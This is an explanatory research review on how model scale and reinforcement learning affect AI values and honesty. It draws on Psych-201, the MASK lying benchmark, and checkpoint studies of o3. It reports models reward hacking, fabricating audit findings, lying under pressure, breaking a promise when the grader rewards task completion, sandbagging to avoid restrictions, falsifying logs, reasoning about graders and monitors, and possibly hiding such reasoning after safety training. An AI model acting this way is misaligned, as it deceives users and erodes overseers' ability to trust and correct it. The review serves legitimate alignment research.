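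A model that rarely tries the trick may stay honest for a long time, but as in Geodesic Research's toy model, that protection is not permanent. It is weakest on hard problems, where honest attempts often fail. Developers have a reason to train on problems that their models sometimes fail, because a model learns nothing from GRPO on problems it always solves.

Soubki and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for the unwanted trait. This requires a way of detecting the trait, which the model may learn to evade. Another option is to audit a sample of answers with a stronger and more expensive checker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov) used the starting model to predict whether an auditing scheme would suppress reward hacking. Their prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, so developers may be able to identify some bad rewards before training on them.

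Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem and partly solved it. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and their second was given for identifying a behaviour that the team had planted in the other model. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to announce conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same model, and they added models with no hidden bad behaviour. After training with this reward, the auditor's investigations scored higher than those of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 (72.7 against 68.0), and it rarely raised false alarms.

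The reward was still imperfect, but it now moved the auditor toward more honest reporting. Rosu and Wang could tell real findings from invented ones because they had planted the hidden behaviours themselves. Developers often lack that advantage, and on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, they might not notice that the reward was reinforcing fabrication.

Imperfect rewards therefore make Byrnes's forecast more plausible for tasks that are hard to check. But if the reward decides which way values move, drift should occur mostly in models trained on tasks with checkers they can exploit, and closing the loopholes early in training should prevent much of it.

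## Whether larger models are more humanlike

If imitation keeps a model's values human, as Byrnes argues, a larger base model should be at least as humanlike as a smaller one. Most studies of model size can't test this because they compare finished models whose post-training also differed, but a few compare base models.

### Base models of different sizes

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 base models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. The models share one architecture and one collection of web text, and differ only in their size and the amount of training. The team measured how well they predicted three kinds of human data:

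- choices in a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101
- answers to the World Values Survey from people of a stated country, age, education and so on
- the latest answers of Americans in a long-running panel study, given the same people's earlier answers

In all three cases, the loss (prediction error) fell in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(loss) ≈ α + β × log(computing)

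Because β is negative, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Computing explained 97% of the variation in loss on the psychology experiments, 88% on the panel study and 85% on the values survey. These models had no post-training, so they learned to predict people from web text alone.

The trend has exceptions. The team also examined 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters, and found slower progress in matching the opinions of groups that English web text represents poorly. Larger models were no better at matching people's risk aversion or people's tendency to apply what they learn about rewards in one task to a related one. Fine-tuning on human data did not produce a size trend on these tasks either, at least between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

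The controlled models are also small by current standards. The largest training run used 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴, or 10,000 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Models that predict text better do not always predict human reading times better. Psychologists use a model's loss on a word, called surprisal, to predict how long people look at that word. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) tests models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters against the eye movements of people reading Chinese. On one set of recordings, the largest model gave the best predictions. On a second, the benefit of adding surprisal peaked at 160 million parameters and was 22% lower for the two largest models. On a third, the smallest model's surprisal improved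 predictions more than three times as much as the largest model's. Large models may predict some words more easily than human readers do.

### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) combines data from hundreds of behavioural experiments into Psych-201, the broadest test of human-likeness. The dataset contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants and is 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response.

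Each human response is scored by the negative log of the probability the model gave it, so lower scores are better. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for English words and another for non-words. If a participant presses R and the model gave R a probability of 80%, the score for that response is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the model gave R 20%, the score is 1.61.

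This measure penalizes overconfidence. If 70% of people choose one of two options, a model that gives that option a 70% probability will average 0.61, the best possible score without further information about each person. A model that gives it a 99% probability will average 1.39, even though both models rate the same option as more likely.

The base version of Qwen2.5-72B did best overall, with an average of 1.557, which is equivalent to giving each human response a probability of about 21%. This is better than it sounds, because many tasks allow far more than two responses.

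Base models improved from one Qwen generation to the next, but this doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a new generation also brings new data and usually more of it. Binz and colleagues plot scores by size within the Qwen3, Llama and Olmo families, but give no slope or test for the trend. The winning model beat newer but smaller base models, which hints that size matters. Alibaba released no base model that large in the latest generations, so nobody can directly compare the winning model with a newer one of its size.

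Post-training made predictions worse in almost every direct comparison. The average change was 0.11 for chat models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision, measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (typical spread) of the individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than a random score from the base model 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

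Overconfidence can't fully explain the decline. If post-training had only made models more confident in the same top answers, they would have picked the most common human response as often as before. But on tasks with a fixed set of options, post-trained models picked people's actual responses less often.

The gap between 0.14 and 0.11 is weak evidence that reasoning training has a special effect. The corresponding percentages are 54% and 53%, and Binz and colleagues report no margin of error for the difference. Among Qwen chat models alone, the average was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Reasoning models also tend to get more post-training overall, so they might drift slightly further even if each kind of training had the same effect per step. And the test measures the probability of each response directly, so a reasoning model doesn't write the chain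 of thought it was trained to use.

The growth in the gap between base and chat models across Qwen generations is more striking, but it has several possible causes. Alibaba changed its post-training over this period, and the base models improved, so they had more predictive skill to lose in post-training. The wider gap does not show that Qwen3.5's chat models predict people worse than Qwen2's did, because the chat models also improved if the base models' gains were larger than the increase in the gap.

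The decline was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. People make systematic mistakes on reasoning problems, and a model trained to solve those problems correctly will give the mistakes a low probability. This lowers only the model's predictive human-likeness. Values are also a small part of the dataset. Of the roughly 110 sets of experiments that Psych-201 adds to its predecessor, the paper classes only two as moral judgment and seven as economic games.

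Post-training does not always reduce human-likeness. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human choices from Psych-101, predicted people's choices on new tasks better than its base model did, with an average *d* of 0.28. Whether post-training made a model more or less humanlike depended on what the training examples encouraged.

*CogBench*, a 2024 study by Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, had reached the opposite conclusion. It tested 40 models and concluded that both larger size and reinforcement learning from human feedback made models behave more like humans. Those were older models, and early base models were often poor at following an experiment's instructions, so post-training could have made them look more human partly by getting them to do the task.

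### What people do and what they approve of

Post-training might make models worse at predicting people because it teaches them how people ought to behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this idea on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller who may be lying. Each model's score was the correlation between its predicted probabilities and people's choices.

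The base model won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. It also won about five times as often as its partner whether both received plain text or the chat format, which the base model had never seen in training. Telling the models to imagine a selfish or emotional player did not eliminate its advantage.

The base models' lead was larger among larger models. The table gives the median lead, in points of correlation.

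| Game | Under 3 billion parameters | 14 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | +0.22 | +0.36 |
| Negotiating a price | +0.35 | +0.43 |
| Repeated two-by-two games | +0.04 | +0.11 |

This is an interaction between scale and post-training, like the one in the invented table of lying rates. It fits the idea that larger base models learn more about how people behave and that post-training overrides more of what they learned. But the leads don't show whether the post-trained models got worse with size or improved more slowly. Developers may also post-train their larger models more heavily.

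The result reversed in simpler settings, where the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. It also won more often in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. From the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely people follow standard theory. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Once players have a history, they punish, forgive and bluff, so a model that predicts approved behaviour will often be wrong.

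This reversal seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training hurt predictions in every domain, including economic games. Both projects use the same collection of one-shot games. One likely reason is that Psych-201 includes a participant's earlier choices in the transcript, so even a one-shot game comes with a history. Another is that correlation, unlike likelihood, does not penalize overconfidence.

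Bini, Cong and colleagues found a similar split in economic decisions. Larger or more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but on questions about beliefs, advanced large models often gave the rational answer instead of the typical human one. The same group of models can therefore become more humanlike on some tasks and less humanlike on others, depending on whether the task has a right answer.

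None of this measures how a model would act. A base model that correctly predicts that a buyer will retaliate might not retaliate when it plays the buyer itself.

### Moral judgments before and after post-training

Moral dilemmas bear more directly on values than word recognition or lotteries do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) presented 22 dilemmas to four chat models and 285 Americans. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work.

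The models were more altruistic than the human participants on the group problems, and more inclined to endorse doing nothing in the moral dilemmas. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Much of their apparent altruism may therefore have been a preference for inaction.

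The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might answer "no" when asked whether someone should leave a meeting to help a roommate, and also when asked whether the person should stay in the meeting. 404 Media reports that this bias was 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the models on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, compared with 4.6 in people.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where these biases came from. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chat version had both biases strongly, while the base version and Centaur did not. This is good evidence that post-training introduced the biases in that family. The comparison doesn't test the effect of scale, and it can't show which stage of training was responsible, because the chat version had been through several.

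A bias toward "no" may also be weak evidence about a model's values. A model that answers "no" chooses a verdict, a word and often a position in a list of options together. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by varying the question, the order of the options and their labels across 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. The largest biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. By contrast, several of the newest models seemed consistent when the question was reversed but still favoured one verdict for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. Asking the models to reason first changed the mixture of biases but did not remove them.

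Other comparisons suggest that post-training modifies moral distinctions that base models already make. *Moral foundations theory* sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate patterns of internal activity for all five in base models from seven families. Post-training strengthened some patterns and weakened others, and the changes differed between families.

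Some inconsistency between judgment and action also predates post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model judges to be right with what it chooses when placed in the situation, and finds that the two differed in Olmo 3 both before and after post-training. In the chat version, the gap was 5.5 percentage points of probability with nothing at stake and 8.4 points when acting well required a sacrifice. People also fail to live up to their own judgments, so successful imitation would produce roughly this kind of gap in a base model.

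Studies that do vary size mostly use finished models, and they disagree. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. He estimated how strongly nine factors, such as age and obeying the law, influenced each model, then measured how far those estimates were from the worldwide human average. This distance was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a tenfold increase in parameters cuts it by 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many parameters. Size explained half of the variation between models.

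Reasoning models, especially smaller ones, were closer to people in this study. This seems to contradict Psych-201, although this study measured how well models matched the average strength of nine preferences, whereas Psych-201 tested how well they predicted individual choices. Takemoto also groups reasoning-trained models with chat models that have reasoning mode switched on, so the result can't separate the effect of training from that of writing out the reasoning.

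*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the reverse trend. Larger and more capable models from every major provider had values further from those of a sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than the adults did to values associated with liberals, and less to values associated with conservatives. The samples of questions and answers were small, and the comparison can't show whether pretraining or post-training caused the trend. The choice of reference group may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since a model can move toward a worldwide average while moving away from Americans.

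### Lying and training compute

The best-known evidence that scale might harm honesty comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Earlier tests often did not separate honesty from knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more human errors, and still larger ones later did better. Neither change showed whether a model's answers matched its beliefs.

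MASK separates honesty from accuracy by comparing the truth, the model's belief and its statement under pressure.

1. The researchers ask the model neutrally, three times, whether the product passed. If the answers agree, they count as its belief. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions provide a further check.
2. In a separate conversation, the model has a task that gives it a reason to mislead, such as writing a reassuring press statement.
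3. Another language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims.

The model lies if it writes that the product passed while believing that it failed. If it mistakenly believes that the product passed, saying so is an honest error. Evasive answers don't count as lies. The automatic labels agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases. When the team later asked GPT-4o in a neutral setting whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time.

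Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more. Training compute had a rank correlation of +87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. A correlation of 100% would mean that ranking the models by compute and by score gave the same order, and −100% would mean the reverse order.

Part of this correlation comes from the definition of the honesty score, which is the share of questions on which a model does *not* lie. A model can't lie about a question on which it has no consistent belief, so ignorance raises its score. For example, two models might each lie in half of the cases where they hold a belief. If one has beliefs about 30% of the questions and the other about 90%, they lie on 15% and 45% of the questions, although they are equally willing to lie.

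The results for the Qwen2.5 chat models show how much this matters. The last column is calculated from the published scores, excluding evasions and missing beliefs.

| Parameters | Accurate belief | Honest | Lied | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
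| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

The lying rate more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the share in the last column rises only from 49% to 68%. In Llama 3.1, that share is 56% at 8 billion parameters, 62% at 70 billion and 56% at 405 billion, with no clear trend. When Ren and colleagues excluded questions on which a model had no belief, the correlation with compute weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

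The remaining correlation can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because all of these models had also been post-trained, which can have a different effect. Llama 3.1 405B lied on 28.0% of questions, compared with 43.5% for the 70B version. DeepSeek-V3 lied on 53.5% and the related R1 on 42.9%. A short instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of the smallest Llama 2 model by 12.2%, a larger change than the 5-point difference in lying between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

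Larger models may also be better at doing what the prompt asks, which in MASK usually means producing something misleading. A weak model that writes a confused press statement is scored as not lying. The finding also covers only models released up to February 2025, when the newest one tested, a preview of GPT-4.5, came out. Developers had not yet greatly expanded reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

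### What a test of scale alone would need

Among models without post-training, larger ones predict most human choices better, with exceptions such as risk aversion and some reading times. This supports the claim that scale makes models imitate people more closely, at least for training budgets up to 10²⁰ operations. It does not show that scale makes a model more honest or kind. The evidence that larger models lie more comes from models that have had post-training, so it can't show that scale itself makes them less honest.

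The most useful missing data are lying rates for base models of several sizes. MASK depends on a model following instructions, which base models do unreliably. Researchers could instead write each situation as a transcript and compare the probabilities the model assigns to a true and a false reply, similar to what Shapira and colleagues did with decisions in games. They would also need to test people under the same pressure, because MASK has no human baseline. Without one, a lying rate that rises with size could mean only that larger models imitate people better.

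A second experiment would give base models of several sizes the same post-training, with and without reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This would fill in the table of model sizes and training methods with measured lying rates. The experiment could start with the 85 models that Ziems and colleagues used, though most are probably too small to learn much from reinforcement learning.

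## What changes during one reinforcement learning run

Checkpoints from a single run share their size, pretraining and any other earlier training, so a reliable difference between an early checkpoint and a late one comes from the training between them.

The best-studied run of this kind produced o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Researchers compared checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, taken before any safety training that could have hidden the changes. The earliest checkpoint comes from partway through the reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows how further training changed o3 but not how the first steps did.

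### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked what the model wrote in its chain of thought. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described in the task. A model is metagaming if it obeys an instruction because a monitor might notice disobedience, even though it does the right thing. The model doesn't have to be correct about the monitor, or know whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

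One kind of metagaming is noticing that a task looks like a test of alignment. The share of o3's responses to alignment tests that included such a statement rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests, so the model wasn't calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense, which another language model judged from the chain of thought, rose on both kinds of test.

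On a test called Log Falsification, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often there just because it wrote more. It seems to have become more likely to raise the question of whether it was being tested, but it got no better at telling real conversations from tests when the researchers asked it to.

The rise also depended on the incentives in the task. In one test, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above a threshold on a quiz, which gave it a possible reason to do badly on purpose. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly during the run. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, they found no such increase.

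Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to some grader or monitor outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these uses only through extensive manual reading, so a count based on obvious words such as "test" would probably miss part of the trend.

### Whether the model behaved worse

A model can think about its grader constantly and still behave well, but in many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions either became more common during the run or stayed at a similar high rate. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked closely at one test in which the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during the run but showed no significant net change, while reasoning about oversight and reward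 increased.

The model never took on a villainous persona like those in the emergent-misalignment experiments. It also showed no misaligned behaviour on some of the tests that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used to detect the wider effects of learned cheating. One possible reason is that o3 had little successful cheating to learn from. OpenAI observed very little of it in the training environments during this part of the run, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately chose environments where cheating worked.

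If Byrnes's argument is right, later checkpoints should lie and cheat more where this raises their score. The rate of misaligned actions rose on some tests, as he predicts, but stayed flat on the survey test. The flat result is weak evidence against him, because training that rarely rewards successful cheating would do little to make a model cheat more. High starting rates also hide increases. By the end of the run, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of Log Falsification samples, so the rate had almost no room to rise.

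Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not read the reason for a misaligned action directly from the model's chain of thought, which often moves back and forth between several guesses about what the task is for. A model might discuss its grader at length and then ignore it, or follow the grader without mentioning it. Researchers therefore have to change a model's beliefs about the grader to find out whether those beliefs affect its behaviour.

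### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with four checkpoints from the o3 run. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained these beliefs into the model with a method called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. Stating the beliefs in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe them, or might treat the prompt as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

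One version of the method uses a harmless choice of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with either a loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension.

1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
2. A language model expands each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the model being tested has no behaviour to copy.
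3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

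If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +40 percentage points. The gap is negative for a model that follows the leadership and zero for a model that ignores both parties.

The two parties have to disagree because a model can otherwise assume that one wants what the other wants. In early trials, the team taught models only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too, so it would look as if it cared about EU law.

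The team converts each rate to log-odds, ln(rate ÷ (1 − rate)), before subtracting and averaging over many tasks. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so averaging the raw differences could hide an effect. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70.

The team checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after training one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, though less than the original model did. Changes in the gap are therefore more reliable than its absolute size.

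### The grader's growing influence on coding style

For the o3 run, the team used three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. It also made every possible pair from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation that should matter little to a programmer. Six pairs, three style choices and two opposite versions of the documents make 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total. The team ran each model on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these include a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the team scored only the style of the code.

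In all three pairings that included the grader, the average gap moved further in the grader's favour between the early and late checkpoints. The three control pairings without a grader changed much less, which suggests that training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

Højmark and colleagues estimate a probability of over 99.9% that the average gap grew for each grader pairing. For the control pairings, the probabilities were 62%, 98% and 84%, so some of those gaps may have grown slightly too. These estimates account for chance in the sampled answers but can't show whether a second reinforcement-learning run would give the same result. The effect also varied between evaluations. On one that combines coding with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained influence relative to users was only 17%.

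### A promise that depends on the grader

The choice between two kinds of quotation mark has no moral significance, so the team also tested honesty. In this test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the permissions the tool requires, the model must promise its supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants tasks finished at any cost. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

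| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept or broke its word largely according to what it believed the grader wanted, even though it had read that the leadership wanted the opposite. In one transcript, which the team picked as a clear example, the model recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasons that the grader will only run the tests, makes the promise and breaks it. A second honesty test, a version of Log Falsification, gave a similar result, with a gap that was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

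The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning, so learning that the grader rewards task completion does not explain the 87%. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the checkpoint far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they all discuss honesty.

These numbers therefore show that o3's honesty came to depend more on the grader during the run, not that o3 became more dishonest. The late checkpoint was also the most honest model in the table when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

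This is close to Byrnes's forecast that a rule against lying will turn into "it's bad to get caught lying". It also fits the view that the reward determines which way values move, since changing what the same checkpoint believed about the reward could make it honest or dishonest. It fits less well with the view that training before reinforcement learning fixes a model's values, because both checkpoints had the same earlier training. It is consistent with the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking, although the experiment did not vary the training.

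The experiment doesn't show what such a model would do when it expects no grader, which may matter more for everyday use.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

The late checkpoint might simply have made better use of the documents. When the researchers asked directly what each party preferred, all four checkpoints answered about equally well, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while working on tasks. Among the longest fifth of responses to the ten dilemma tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the preferences about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%.

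When the team kept only the responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pairing. This check is limited because it discards about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's responses on the ten dilemma tasks. Recalling the documents may also be part of reward-seeking. On the four other evaluations, the models mentioned the grader's wishes far more than anyone else's, as a reward-seeking model probably would.

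Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation, since the gap also grew among responses of similar length. It also seems less likely that the late checkpoint found the documents about graders more believable than the rest. When asked how realistic the documents seemed, it gave slightly lower ratings than the early checkpoint for every party.

A bigger concern is that a different method did not show the same trend. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the gap did not grow consistently from early to late, and in some versions it shrank. On five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on one.

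Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint suspects a test more often, which makes its response to a stated preference hard to interpret. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general. Both explanations for its response are plausible, especially given the rise in metagaming. But the team expected reward-seeking to grow and defends the fine-tuning method partly on the grounds that it gives the expected result, so independent evidence for the method is valuable.

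### Before and after training that rewards cheating

Some of that evidence comes from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, with RLVR on coding tasks that a model could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured both models before and after this training, using the choice between comprehensions and loops.

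The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This is consistent with the earlier judgment of Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat on tests seems to have made the models more attentive to graders in general.

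The comparison doesn't include a copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was impossible, so some of the increase could come from reinforcement learning itself. The o3 results suggest this, since the model's gap grew during a run in which OpenAI observed little successful cheating. Undetected cheating could also explain that growth.

The measurement has limits for all of these models. It mostly uses short, simple programming tasks, but the greatest concern is long, complex work. Fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents also creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. The team argues that the documents contain only facts about the parties, but it did not compare the models broadly before and after fine-tuning.

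### What safety training changed

OpenAI's released version of o3 had also been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared it with the late checkpoint on several tests, and the results varied greatly from test to test.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification: report bad readings truthfully or falsify them to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
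| Impossible Coding Task: admit that a task can't be done or claim to have done it | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Sandbagging: answer a quiz properly or do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On Log Falsification, the change is very large. This suggests that if reinforcement learning does damage a model's values, later training can reverse much of the visible effect. But on the sandbagging test, the released model reasoned about oversight more than the late checkpoint did and misbehaved more often, so later training doesn't always reverse it.

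The fall from 95.2% to 0.7% could mean that safety training taught the model to value honesty, so it now reports truthfully. It could also mean that the model still reasons about graders but no longer writes that reasoning down, or that it has learned to behave well in situations that look like alignment tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) notes more generally that removing bad behaviour and teaching a model to conceal it can look the same from the outside.

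An experiment in that work suggests that concealment is a real possibility. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 extra training against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. On tests unlike the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the same kind of training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable.

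The researchers also edited the model's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and less common when they added it. So at least some of the good behaviour on these tests depended on that reasoning, which the extra training also increased.

Contrastive fine-tuning could help show whether safety training repaired o3 or only taught it to conceal its reasoning. The released model's honesty should no longer depend much on what it believes the grader rewards if safety training repaired it, but should still depend heavily on that belief if it only learned concealment. Højmark and colleagues applied the method only to o3 checkpoints from before safety training, so their results don't answer this question.

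Even a real repair might not last. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention that when OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capability training, the models' reasoning about the reward process increased again. They did not investigate this in depth, but it would matter a good deal for developers who alternate between safety and capability training.

Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only reasoning that a model wrote down.

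### Evidence from other models

The contrastive results come from one run at one company. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that spoken metagaming also increased during OpenAI's more recent runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the contrastive study, cites related findings at Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this tracking could affect its behavior. Neither finding is a direct measure of reward-seeking, but together they make it less likely that o3 was an anomaly.

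Results from open models are more mixed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. It reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with open models and tools, found consistent cheating, but wider misalignment on only some tests.

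The reproduction also found that when training included a penalty for diverging from a reference model, the model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Such a penalty may therefore sometimes preserve honest-looking reasoning without preventing cheating.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints can be compared across all stages of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave these checkpoints 1,000 prompts from the MASK honesty test and sampled three responses to each. Another language model judged whether each response showed any awareness of being evaluated.

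| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Both models showed more awareness after SFT. RLVR clearly increased it further only in the larger model, and the small increase in the 7-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. Nearly all the signs of awareness after SFT were weak or ambiguous.

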